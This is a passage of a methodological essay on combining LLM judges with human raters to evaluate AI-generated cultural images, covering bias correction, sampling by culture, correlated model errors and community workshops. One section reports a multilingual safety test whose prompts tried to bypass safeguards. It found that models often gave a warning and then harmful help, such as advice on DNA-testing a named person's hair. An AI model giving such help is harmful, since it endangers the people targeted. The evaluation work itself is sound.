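A judge that makes as many mistakes as the image model is of limited help in finding the model's mistakes. Suppose a model draws 900 of 1,000 pictures well, and the judge's verdict is correct on 900 of the 1,000. If all the judge's errors are false alarms, it rejects 200 pictures, only half of which are bad. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the gain is 1.8. If the judge instead misses 50 bad pictures and rejects 50 good ones, the gain falls to about 1.25. If it approves everything, it still agrees with people 90 percent of the time but saves no work.

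The same limit applies to a model that usually fails, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" doesn't change the correlation. The test is then whether the judge is right more often than someone who rejects everything. In the study of community rubrics by Johnson's group, GPT-4o clearly passed this test only for the guide cane. For the mridangam, its error rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.20, so using it would be like having about 25 percent more human labels.

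Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with GPT-4 and other strong models of the time as judges. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the possible gain always stayed below two. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the possible gain, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was about as good as the judge or better.

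Today's judges are much better than GPT-4, but the theorem compares the judge with the model it evaluates, and the evaluated models have improved too. If an image model gets 95 percent of its weddings right, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 95 percent of the time. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can give up to a fourfold gain. Such a judge is most likely when checking an output is much easier than producing it, for example because the judge has an answer key.

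High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If a judge agrees with people on 90 percent of each model's outputs, its average can be up to 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for another. Dorner and colleagues showed how this can reverse a ranking. They took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and corrected some of its mistakes to create two fictitious, better models. With GPT-4's answers as the key, the better models scored lower, because GPT-4 marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

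An automated judge of cultural pictures could make the same error with an image model that learns a detail the judge can't recognize. Researchers who compare models therefore have to measure the judge's error separately for each model. With 300 human labels per model, a leaderboard of ten models needs 3,000 labels.

### Sampling by culture

A judge's error can also differ between cultures. Suppose it overrates half of the 10,000 pictures by 0.34 on average and the other half, which come from different countries, by 0.04. The average error is 0.19, so the corrected total of 0.61 is still right. But subtracting 0.19 from each country's score would leave the first group 0.15 too high on average and the second 0.15 too low.

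Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) address this in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* by dividing the collection into groups, or strata, before sampling. Each group gets its own correction, weight for the machine scores and number of human labels. The overall score is the average of the groups' corrected scores, weighted by each group's share of the collection.

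To use human ratings most efficiently, researchers should give each group a number of ratings proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the gap between human and weighted machine scores. If two groups are equally large and these standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.5, the first should get 86 of 300 ratings and the second 214. The second group needs more because its machine scores are a less reliable guide to the human ones.

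This division gives the most precise overall average, but a study of culture usually also needs a figure for each country. With 300 labels spread over ten countries, each country gets 30, and human ratings alone have a margin of error of about ±0.17 per country. A judge with a correlation of 0.31 would barely narrow that margin. Small communities need enough raters of their own, even if their pictures hardly affect the overall average.

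In simulations by Fisch and colleagues, dividing the data into groups helped when the judge's bias or noise differed between groups, and did no harm when the groups were alike. They also tested the method on real ratings of summaries in several languages, where 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about as much certainty as 600 human ratings alone. However, they grouped the summaries by the judge's score, not by language, so this isn't direct evidence about sampling by culture.

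A simpler design may give most of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used the machine only to decide which outputs people rate. In the running example, people would rate 240 of the 8,000 approved pictures and 60 of the 2,000 rejected ones. The researchers would then average the human ratings in each group and weight the two averages 80 to 20.

When Liu and colleagues divided outputs into ten bands by score, adding a correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent in their main tests. Outputs in the same band have similar machine scores, which leaves little variation for the correction to use. Their data were human judgements of text answers, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on cultural pictures.

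They also found risks in more elaborate designs. Collecting few human labels for outputs the judge was confident about could increase the error, because people's verdicts on those outputs sometimes varied a lot. A judge could be just as confident, but wrong, about a depiction of an Iranian family eating on the floor. In one set of tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 88 to 94 percent of the time. More accurate scores for individual systems also didn't always help to pick the best one.

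Some researchers use the judge's error rates to correct the score. If a judge approves 97 percent of good pictures, 55 percent of bad ones, and 80 percent of all pictures, the share of good pictures must be (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.97 − 0.55), or about 0.60. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in the estimate, assumes they lie within known limits, and lets them vary between parts of the data. Letting them vary is essential for cultural pictures, because a judge that rarely approves a bad picture of a Polish wedding may often approve a bad one of a Hindu wedding.

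Rubrics pose another problem, because people check individual criteria while the published score covers the whole image. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) solves a similar problem for search engines, where people judge individual documents and the score covers the whole query.

### What if the human ratings are wrong?

The correction doesn't require raters to agree. Random errors in their ratings widen the margin but don't bias the average gap.

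The usual margin can be too narrow, however, because its formula assumes that ratings are independent and leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of raters. Suppose average strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.10. The margin in the example then grows from ±0.05 to about ±0.12 if three people rate 100 pictures each, but only to about ±0.06 if thirty people rate ten each. Both designs use 300 ratings, so a project with a fixed budget should spread its ratings over many people.

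Other methods first try to correct errors in the human labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) traces these methods back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the true labels together with each rater's pattern of errors. Later versions also estimate each item's difficulty. Like the simplest form of cultural consensus theory, the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, so it would treat a real difference of opinion as a rater's error.

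*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) deals with items that allow more than one reasonable rating. One of its measures compares the distribution of human ratings with the judge's. For the Hindu wedding without a fire, a judge that always returns 0.25 could match the raters' average even if no rater gave that score. Researchers can also apply the correction to the share of people who object to a picture, which keeps more of the raters' disagreement than an average score does.

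Disagreement among raters can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, judges often appear to match or surpass people if they are compared with pooled human labels. This is an easier test than comparing one person with another, because a pooled label contains less noise than one person's rating.

None of these methods can remove an error that the raters share. Suppose that everyone who knows a culture would approve 50 percent of the pictures on average, but the people whom a project can recruit online, who are mostly young and live in cities, approve 62 percent. On average, the corrected estimate equals

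machine's score − (machine's score − recruited raters' score) = recruited raters' score

The machine's bias cancels out, and the calculation doesn't include the community's 50 percent. With a hundred times as many ratings from the same kinds of people, and a proportionally larger collection, the margin would shrink from ±0.05 to ±0.005. The estimate would still be 12 points too high, but the narrower interval would make it look more certain.

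A project could treat the online ratings as the cheap, biased scores and correct them with ratings from a small panel that better represents the community. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to crowdworkers as well as to machines, so the same limits on savings would apply here. The panel's view would become the standard, and any bias in how the project chose the panel would remain.

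### A museum benchmark with 3,187 human labels

For the museum benchmark Pothen, Jiang and colleagues asked nine models to name the title, culture, period, origin and creator of 750 objects from their pictures. A text-only judge then compared the answers with the museums' records. To choose the judge, they tested four candidates against 3,187 human labels. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agreed with the labels most closely, with a kappa of 0.79, and the others ranged from 0.68 to 0.75.

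The winning judge's kappa is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two people, but that doesn't mean the judge is more reliable than a person. The 0.77 measures agreement between the two people's first, independent labels, while the judge was compared with the final labels, after a third person had settled the disagreements.

In the full run, the chosen judge's kappa was 0.76. For yes-or-no labels with similar approval rates, kappa is close to the correlation, so each human label combined with the judge's scores would be as informative as roughly 2.4 human labels alone. The gain is this large because the judge could check answers against the museum's record, which is much easier than identifying an object such as a butter dish from only a picture, as the models had to do.

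Jiang's group published human and machine scores for the same 584 outputs but didn't use the difference between them to correct the totals. The last column below shows the totals with that correction.

| | Judge, all outputs | Judge, 584 outputs | People, same 584 | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of fields that match | 44.0% | 42.3% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| Every field except the title matches | 13.3% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 9.9% |
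| All five fields match | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The judge's scores were too low for single fields but too high when four fields had to match together. Researchers therefore need a separate correction for each figure they publish. The corrected totals are only approximate, because 72 otherwise valid outputs lacked a human label for at least one field, and those outputs may have differed from the rest.

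The sample is much too small to correct the ranking of the nine models. The human raters found no more than four outputs per model in which all five fields matched, and their ranking on this measure had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the judge's.

The human labels also have limits as a standard. The three annotators were co-authors of the study without specialist training in the traditions involved, and Jiang and colleagues state that the labels measure agreement with the catalogue, not cultural correctness. If a museum has attributed a vase to the wrong culture, a model that names the right one will be marked wrong, and the correction will not fix the error because the human labels follow the catalogue too.

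### Ten languages and ten sets of raters

Government institutes ran a larger comparison of model judges and people, this time on the safety of AI responses. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) introduced the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages with a set of 699 prompts, though some languages used only part of it. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and institutes with speakers of the language reviewed the verdicts.

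| Language | Responses on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less in each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the test.

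These rates aren't enough to correct the judge's scores. Its acceptance rate for Japanese would be 18.9 points too high if it had wrongly accepted all the disputed responses, but exactly right if half the errors went each way. Responses commonly gave a warning and then harmful help, which suggests that the judge was usually too lenient, but a correction requires the number of errors in each direction for each language. The institutes avoided the problem by letting the human verdict take precedence in the published safety results.

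The differences between languages may also reflect differences between annotators. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. A strict annotator in one country and a lenient one in another could produce different disagreement rates even if the judge were equally good in both languages. Several people per language would have to label the same responses independently to separate the annotators' effect from the judge's accuracy.

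A follow-up exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported that model judges often disagreed with people in this exercise too, and could not yet reliably replace them.

The Cantonese test shows how much an evaluation can depend on which speakers of a language set the standard. Canada's institute translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so no infringement was possible there.

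## Whether combining methods solves the problem or moves it

Canada's institute had to decide whose laws and norms applied before anyone could tell whether the model judge was right. Every hybrid evaluation requires a similar decision. Supporters of hybrids argue that the errors of automated scores and human raters cancel out, but critics question who makes that decision.

### The argument for hybrids

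The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human ratings are noisy, but on average they are close to the construct.
2. Machine scores are repeatable, but biased.
3. People and machines make largely independent errors.
4. An evaluation that uses both therefore beats one that uses either alone.

Independence matters because a second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose a rater wrongly passes 20 of 100 bad wedding pictures and a model judge wrongly passes 30. If their errors are independent, the judge passes 30 percent of the 20 that the rater missed, so 6 bad pictures get past both. If the judge misses everything the rater misses, all 20 get past both.

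Some hybrid methods work even when human and machine errors are not independent. For example, researchers can correct machine scores with a random sample of human ratings, whatever mistakes the machine makes, because they are trying to estimate the raters' average. But the errors need to be independent when researchers treat agreement between people and software as evidence that both are right.

### Are people close and machines steady?

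How well human ratings measure the construct depends on who gives them. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues had people from eight countries rate AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. One picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen, which are German. The group's only Swiss German gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence, while two French-speaking Swiss gave it 5 and 4. All three would have met a requirement that raters be Swiss, and a majority vote would have approved the picture.

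Some online raters may not come from the country they are meant to represent. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researcher Litman found that what looked like bots were people in other countries who answered surveys for money and often knew little English.

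Human ratings aren't always noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored AI-generated responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, similar to the agreement among the trained volunteers in the early hybrid study. With so little noise, random error can't explain much of the disagreement between these raters and a model judge, but the raters' agreement doesn't show whether their scores or the judge's measure the construct more accurately.

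The second premise holds for a metric with fixed weights, which gives the same score every time for the same input, but it may not hold for a model judge. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites medical research in which repeated runs on identical inputs gave inconsistent answers. With a closed image generator, the picture itself can also change. Kiden and colleagues noticed that pictures downloaded from Gemini sometimes had different clothes and faces from the versions on the screen. If a study showed raters one version and gave software the other, it would be comparing scores for different pictures.

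### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Much of the evidence that people and models make errors independently comes from outside the study of culture. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) had 136 people and four multimodal models sort real photographs of things like damaged goods from AI-generated copies. The models' errors correlated strongly with one another but hardly at all with people's errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on 2,133 medical cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the models' errors differed more from people's errors than from one another's.

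People and models also seem to have difficulty with different items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared which summaries were unusually difficult for each to score. Difficulty for expert raters and difficulty for the larger models had a rank correlation of only 0.09, although the two groups' quality scores correlated at 0.69.

Combining human and model judgments doesn't help much if both do badly, even when their errors are independent. On pictures from Gemini 3 Pro, the people in the study by Tan and colleagues were right 48.5 percent of the time, and the models detected an average of 5.9 percent of the fakes. If their errors were fully independent, flagging every picture that either a person or a model suspected would catch about 51.5 percent of the fakes. Adding a model would cause no extra false alarms, since none of the four models called a real photograph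 fake, but it would raise detection by only three percentage points.

Adding more models is a poor substitute for adding people, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using more accurate models as judges may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share they have in common.

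Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted shared errors into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when they judged how one sentence relates to another, so the panel was worth 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. By the same calculation, human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The nine models' majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

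Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided them. When nine models all give the answer that a large minority chose, the formula counts nine identical mistakes. But a task in which judges chose the better of two responses also gave 2.0 votes, so the result doesn't depend on those items alone.

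Rubrics don't remove the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, against about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the different designs to fail in different places. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. They mostly gave lower marks than people did, so part of the difference may come from conventions that the raters followed but that were not in the rubric.

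Model judges also tend to favor outputs like their own. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analyzed 1.29 million scores for image captions written by 12 models. Many of the models favored their own captions, and some favored those of related models, possibly because they share components and training material. A judge could also prefer its own outputs because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and a trusted set of judgments. These findings about captions don't prove that GPT-4o overrates pictures from OpenAI's image models. But a similar bias is suspected in CLIP, which may overrate Stable Diffusion's pictures because both models learned from the same web collection.

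Statistical methods can account for some of this dependence. *JABER* (2026) describes one called CARE, which tries to separate the quality of an output from other factors that sway several judges at once. But it is hard to tell which common factor is quality. If every judge thinks a Hindu wedding looks complete without a fire, they will agree on a picture that lacks one just as they would on a good picture, and only information from outside the panel can correct the mistake.

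### How people and models come to share errors

People and image models can learn the same mistake from the same film. Mexican evaluators in the study by Kiden and colleagues traced the colorful decorations in many pictures to Pixar's *Coco*, which popularized a style used for the Day of the Dead, not in everyday life. South Korean evaluators recognized the conventions of television dramas. Evaluators from each country noticed these borrowings, but someone who knows Mexico mainly from *Coco* might think the decorations are authentic, and an automated judge trained on pictures from the web might score them as authentic too. This kind of shared error is therefore mostly a risk when the raters are outsiders.

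Raters can also make the same errors as a model if they ask a chatbot for the answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers that appeared to come from AI. The best evidence on how often this happens suggests that it is rare. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific with their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of the submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for nearly two-thirds of those.

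Suspected AI use varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same survey to Americans on two platforms in 2025. They suspected that under 10 percent of participants on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk had AI help with their written answers. CulturalFrames used Prolific, so chatbots probably had little effect on its ratings. However, the workers Sehgal and colleagues observed lived in the United States, Britain and Canada, which leaves out most of the benchmark's ten countries. More than half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own detector doesn't check.

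In the earlier correction example, the judge approved 81 percent of the sampled pictures and people approved 62 percent. If 1 percent of the supposedly human ratings came from a chatbot that scores like the judge, the measured human approval rate would be 62.2 percent, which is harmless. If 80 percent did, the rate would be 77.2 percent, and the measured gap would shrink from 19 points to less than 4. The judge would look almost unbiased because most of the ratings used to check it came from a chatbot that scores the same way.

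Researchers sometimes create the same dependence themselves by showing people a model's answer first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but worked no faster. Models' measured performance rose significantly when the researchers scored them against the assisted labels. People who check model-written descriptions of a culture, as in CULTIVATE, may be influenced in the same way, so its 90 percent approval rate could be somewhat too high.

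Human judgments can also influence a model's. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3 percent when it answered first.

AI assistance can make people's errors less alike. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (Amoei et al., 2025), help from a predictive AI system during the task cut a measure of shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7 and increased the benefit of majority voting. But such advice helps when it is usually right. In another trial described in the paper, physicians who received incorrect recommendations lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Current models' advice about a little-documented ceremony could well make raters less accurate too.

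Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that hospitals could use to measure directly how often clinicians and models are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians record their verdicts before seeing the model's, and auditors then count the cases in which only one of them was wrong and those in which both were. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 95 and the model on 75. Independent errors would coincide on about 7 cases, so finding 15 would mean that the errors overlap more than chance would predict. Proving that errors are close to independent takes far more data. At these error rates, a clinician and model with truly independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

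The same audit would work for pictures of the Lotus Tower, because the auditors could check a photograph to see who was wrong. It wouldn't work for a dispute about whether a Punjabi woman should be shown with her head covered, because the auditors would first have to choose the right answer.

### The argument that the problem moves

The opposing argument is that combining methods moves the measurement problem into the choice of standard instead of solving it. Every hybrid method compares outputs with a standard supplied by particular people or data, and agreement with that standard can't show that the standard is right.

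Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compares one model judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so noise in the crowd's ratings doesn't explain why the judge matched the experts better than the crowd. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the two panels were apparently measuring different things. A researcher would have found the judge useless after hiring only the crowd, but quite good after hiring only the experts. The usual correction for noise wouldn't have revealed a problem with either conclusion. Similarly, statistical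 correction of machine scores leaves in place any bias that the recruited raters share.

The argument is right that agreement alone can't validate a standard, but researchers can also ask a second group from the same culture or look at what happens when a publisher uses the approved pictures. Each further test brings in somebody else's standard, so the problem never quite disappears. Still, a standard that has survived several such tests deserves more trust than an untested one.

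### What a written standard can and can't do

The strongest reply is that moving a problem can be progress. A written rubric is easier to inspect than a trained metric, so community members can dispute it too. For example, a drum maker who uses another wood can ask to change the line in Johnson and colleagues' mridangam rubric that requires jackwood. Others can dispute the request, and the machine can rescore every picture under both versions to show how much the change affects the scores.

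The reply assumes that the people depicted have some power to change the text. Participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops worried that companies would extract cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over it. One participant from Kenya said that considering people's needs only afterwards isn't meaningful engagement. If a company collects criteria once and never returns, the community can't revise the standard, even though anyone can inspect it.

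A written standard can also become outdated as a culture changes. Ugandan evaluators objected to pictures full of grass-thatched huts, and one said a house needn't look like that in 2025. A rubric based on older photographs might have required the thatch. Qadri and colleagues draw on media studies to argue that people continually interpret and contest representation, so even a rubric that everyone accepts today records a temporary agreement. Dating each rubric and reviewing it regularly would help.

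Revision can't add what nobody can put into words. A participant from Switzerland found all the generated pictures "kind of off" but couldn't explain why. Other workshop participants warned that relying too much on countable features could bias an evaluation toward whatever is easy to count.

A partial remedy is to ask people for an overall rating of some pictures as well as applying the rubric. If pictures that meet every criterion still get poor ratings, the rubric is incomplete, though the ratings wouldn't show what is missing. Such pictures may be common, because satisfaction wasn't strongly related to judgments of a picture's content in the ratings that Kiden and colleagues collected.

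### What each design does to each kind of error

| Source of error | Scores side by side | People set the standard, a machine applies it | Machine scores corrected with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater error | Unchanged: the metric doesn't enter the human average | Reduced: a rubric or training set pools many people's judgments | Reduced: machine scores add precision, though little when they track ratings poorly |
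| Rater bias | Unchanged: a conflict with the metric doesn't show who is wrong | Hidden: the bias becomes part of the standard and affects every later score | Hidden: the estimate moves to the raters' view, with a narrow margin of error |
| Machine bias | Unchanged: readers can see the conflict, but nobody corrects the score | Hidden: the judge's mistakes appear under the community's name | Reduced: the correction removes the average gap between machine and raters |
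| Badly defined construct | Unchanged: each rater and metric measures something different | Reduced: people have to write down what counts, unless the machine only learns from ratings | Hidden: a vague question produces a precise-looking number |
| Several legitimate standards | Hidden: each method reports one average | Hidden: a single rubric leaves out disputed criteria | Hidden: one corrected average replaces the different views |

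The entries describe common practices, and researchers can improve on several of these. For example, they can publish individual ratings, write two rubrics when a community is divided, or correct the scores separately for each group's view.

The most debatable entry is the one for machine bias when a machine applies people's criteria. "Reduced" might be fairer for weak judges, because the written descriptions in CULTIVATE helped them a great deal. But someone who saw only the final scores from the community's drum rubric would probably mistake GPT-4o's wrong approvals for the community's opinion.

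### Changing the process instead of the score

Kiden and colleagues originally planned a benchmark too. They gathered elements of culture from 27 studies and took the list to three two-hour online workshops with 34 people, most of them experts, who added items such as gait and tribal marks. But participants, especially those with a background in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. The researchers gave up the benchmark and kept the list as a source of prompts.

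The method they developed instead has six steps:

1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are and how they belong to the culture.
2. The group fixes the exact prompts.
3. Before seeing any pictures, each evaluator writes down what they should and shouldn't include.
4. The group generates at least three pictures for each prompt.
5. Evaluators score every picture against their expectations and record their reasons.
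6. People from the same culture discuss the results.

Having evaluators write their expectations before seeing the model's pictures makes each person's standard explicit and keeps the pictures from shaping it. The scores cover how believable and coherent a picture is, whether it contains stereotypes or demeaning content, and how the evaluator feels about it.

The researchers tried the method on 312 Gemini pictures, made from 13 prompts for each of eight countries. Team members rated the pictures of their own countries, together with 16 other evaluators. They found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures and judged about half of those to be demeaning as well.

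The discussions changed how several scores should be read. Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every picture but called none demeaning, because the pictures matched an idealized image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. Ugandan evaluators called 60 percent of theirs demeaning and feared that pictures of rural poverty would keep tourists away. A ranking by stereotypes alone would have placed Switzerland as the worst-served country. Irish evaluators reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of families, but in discussion they described the constant presence of alcohol as a series of small insults. They had laughed at the pictures, which may explain the mild scores.

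The Nigerian group called only 3 percent of the pictures demeaning. But at least one picture seemed demeaning to the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, and not to the two men. Agreement was high in the Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age. Kiden and colleagues infer that similar people agree more, which is plausible, but with about three people per country they can't separate the effects of age or gender from personality.

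Collecting this detail takes a lot of work. The trial covered less than a tenth as many pictures as CulturalFrames and only one image model, and the groups would have to meet again to evaluate a new version. The researchers recruited the outside evaluators through convenience sampling, so the percentages are weak evidence about whole countries. Pictures from similar prompts were also suspiciously alike, perhaps because Gemini was reusing earlier images, which makes it hard to judge how varied the model's output is.

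The method uses no automated score, so it isn't a hybrid. It still needs a standard, which is what a few named kinds of people expected to see. Readers can find out who those people were and where they disagreed, which they can't do with most averages, but they can't use the results to rank ten models.

A hybrid could also include channels for people to report a bad picture and explain what is wrong with it, as workshop participants suggested. Amoei and colleagues recommend that when a clinician and a model disagree, a second clinician should judge the case independently. For cultural pictures, that would mean another rater from the same community who hasn't seen either verdict. If an automated judge and a rater disagreed on 15 percent of 1,000 pictures, the rule would require 150 extra ratings. It would miss every error the two share, so some of the extra ratings should go to a random sample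 of pictures on which they agreed.
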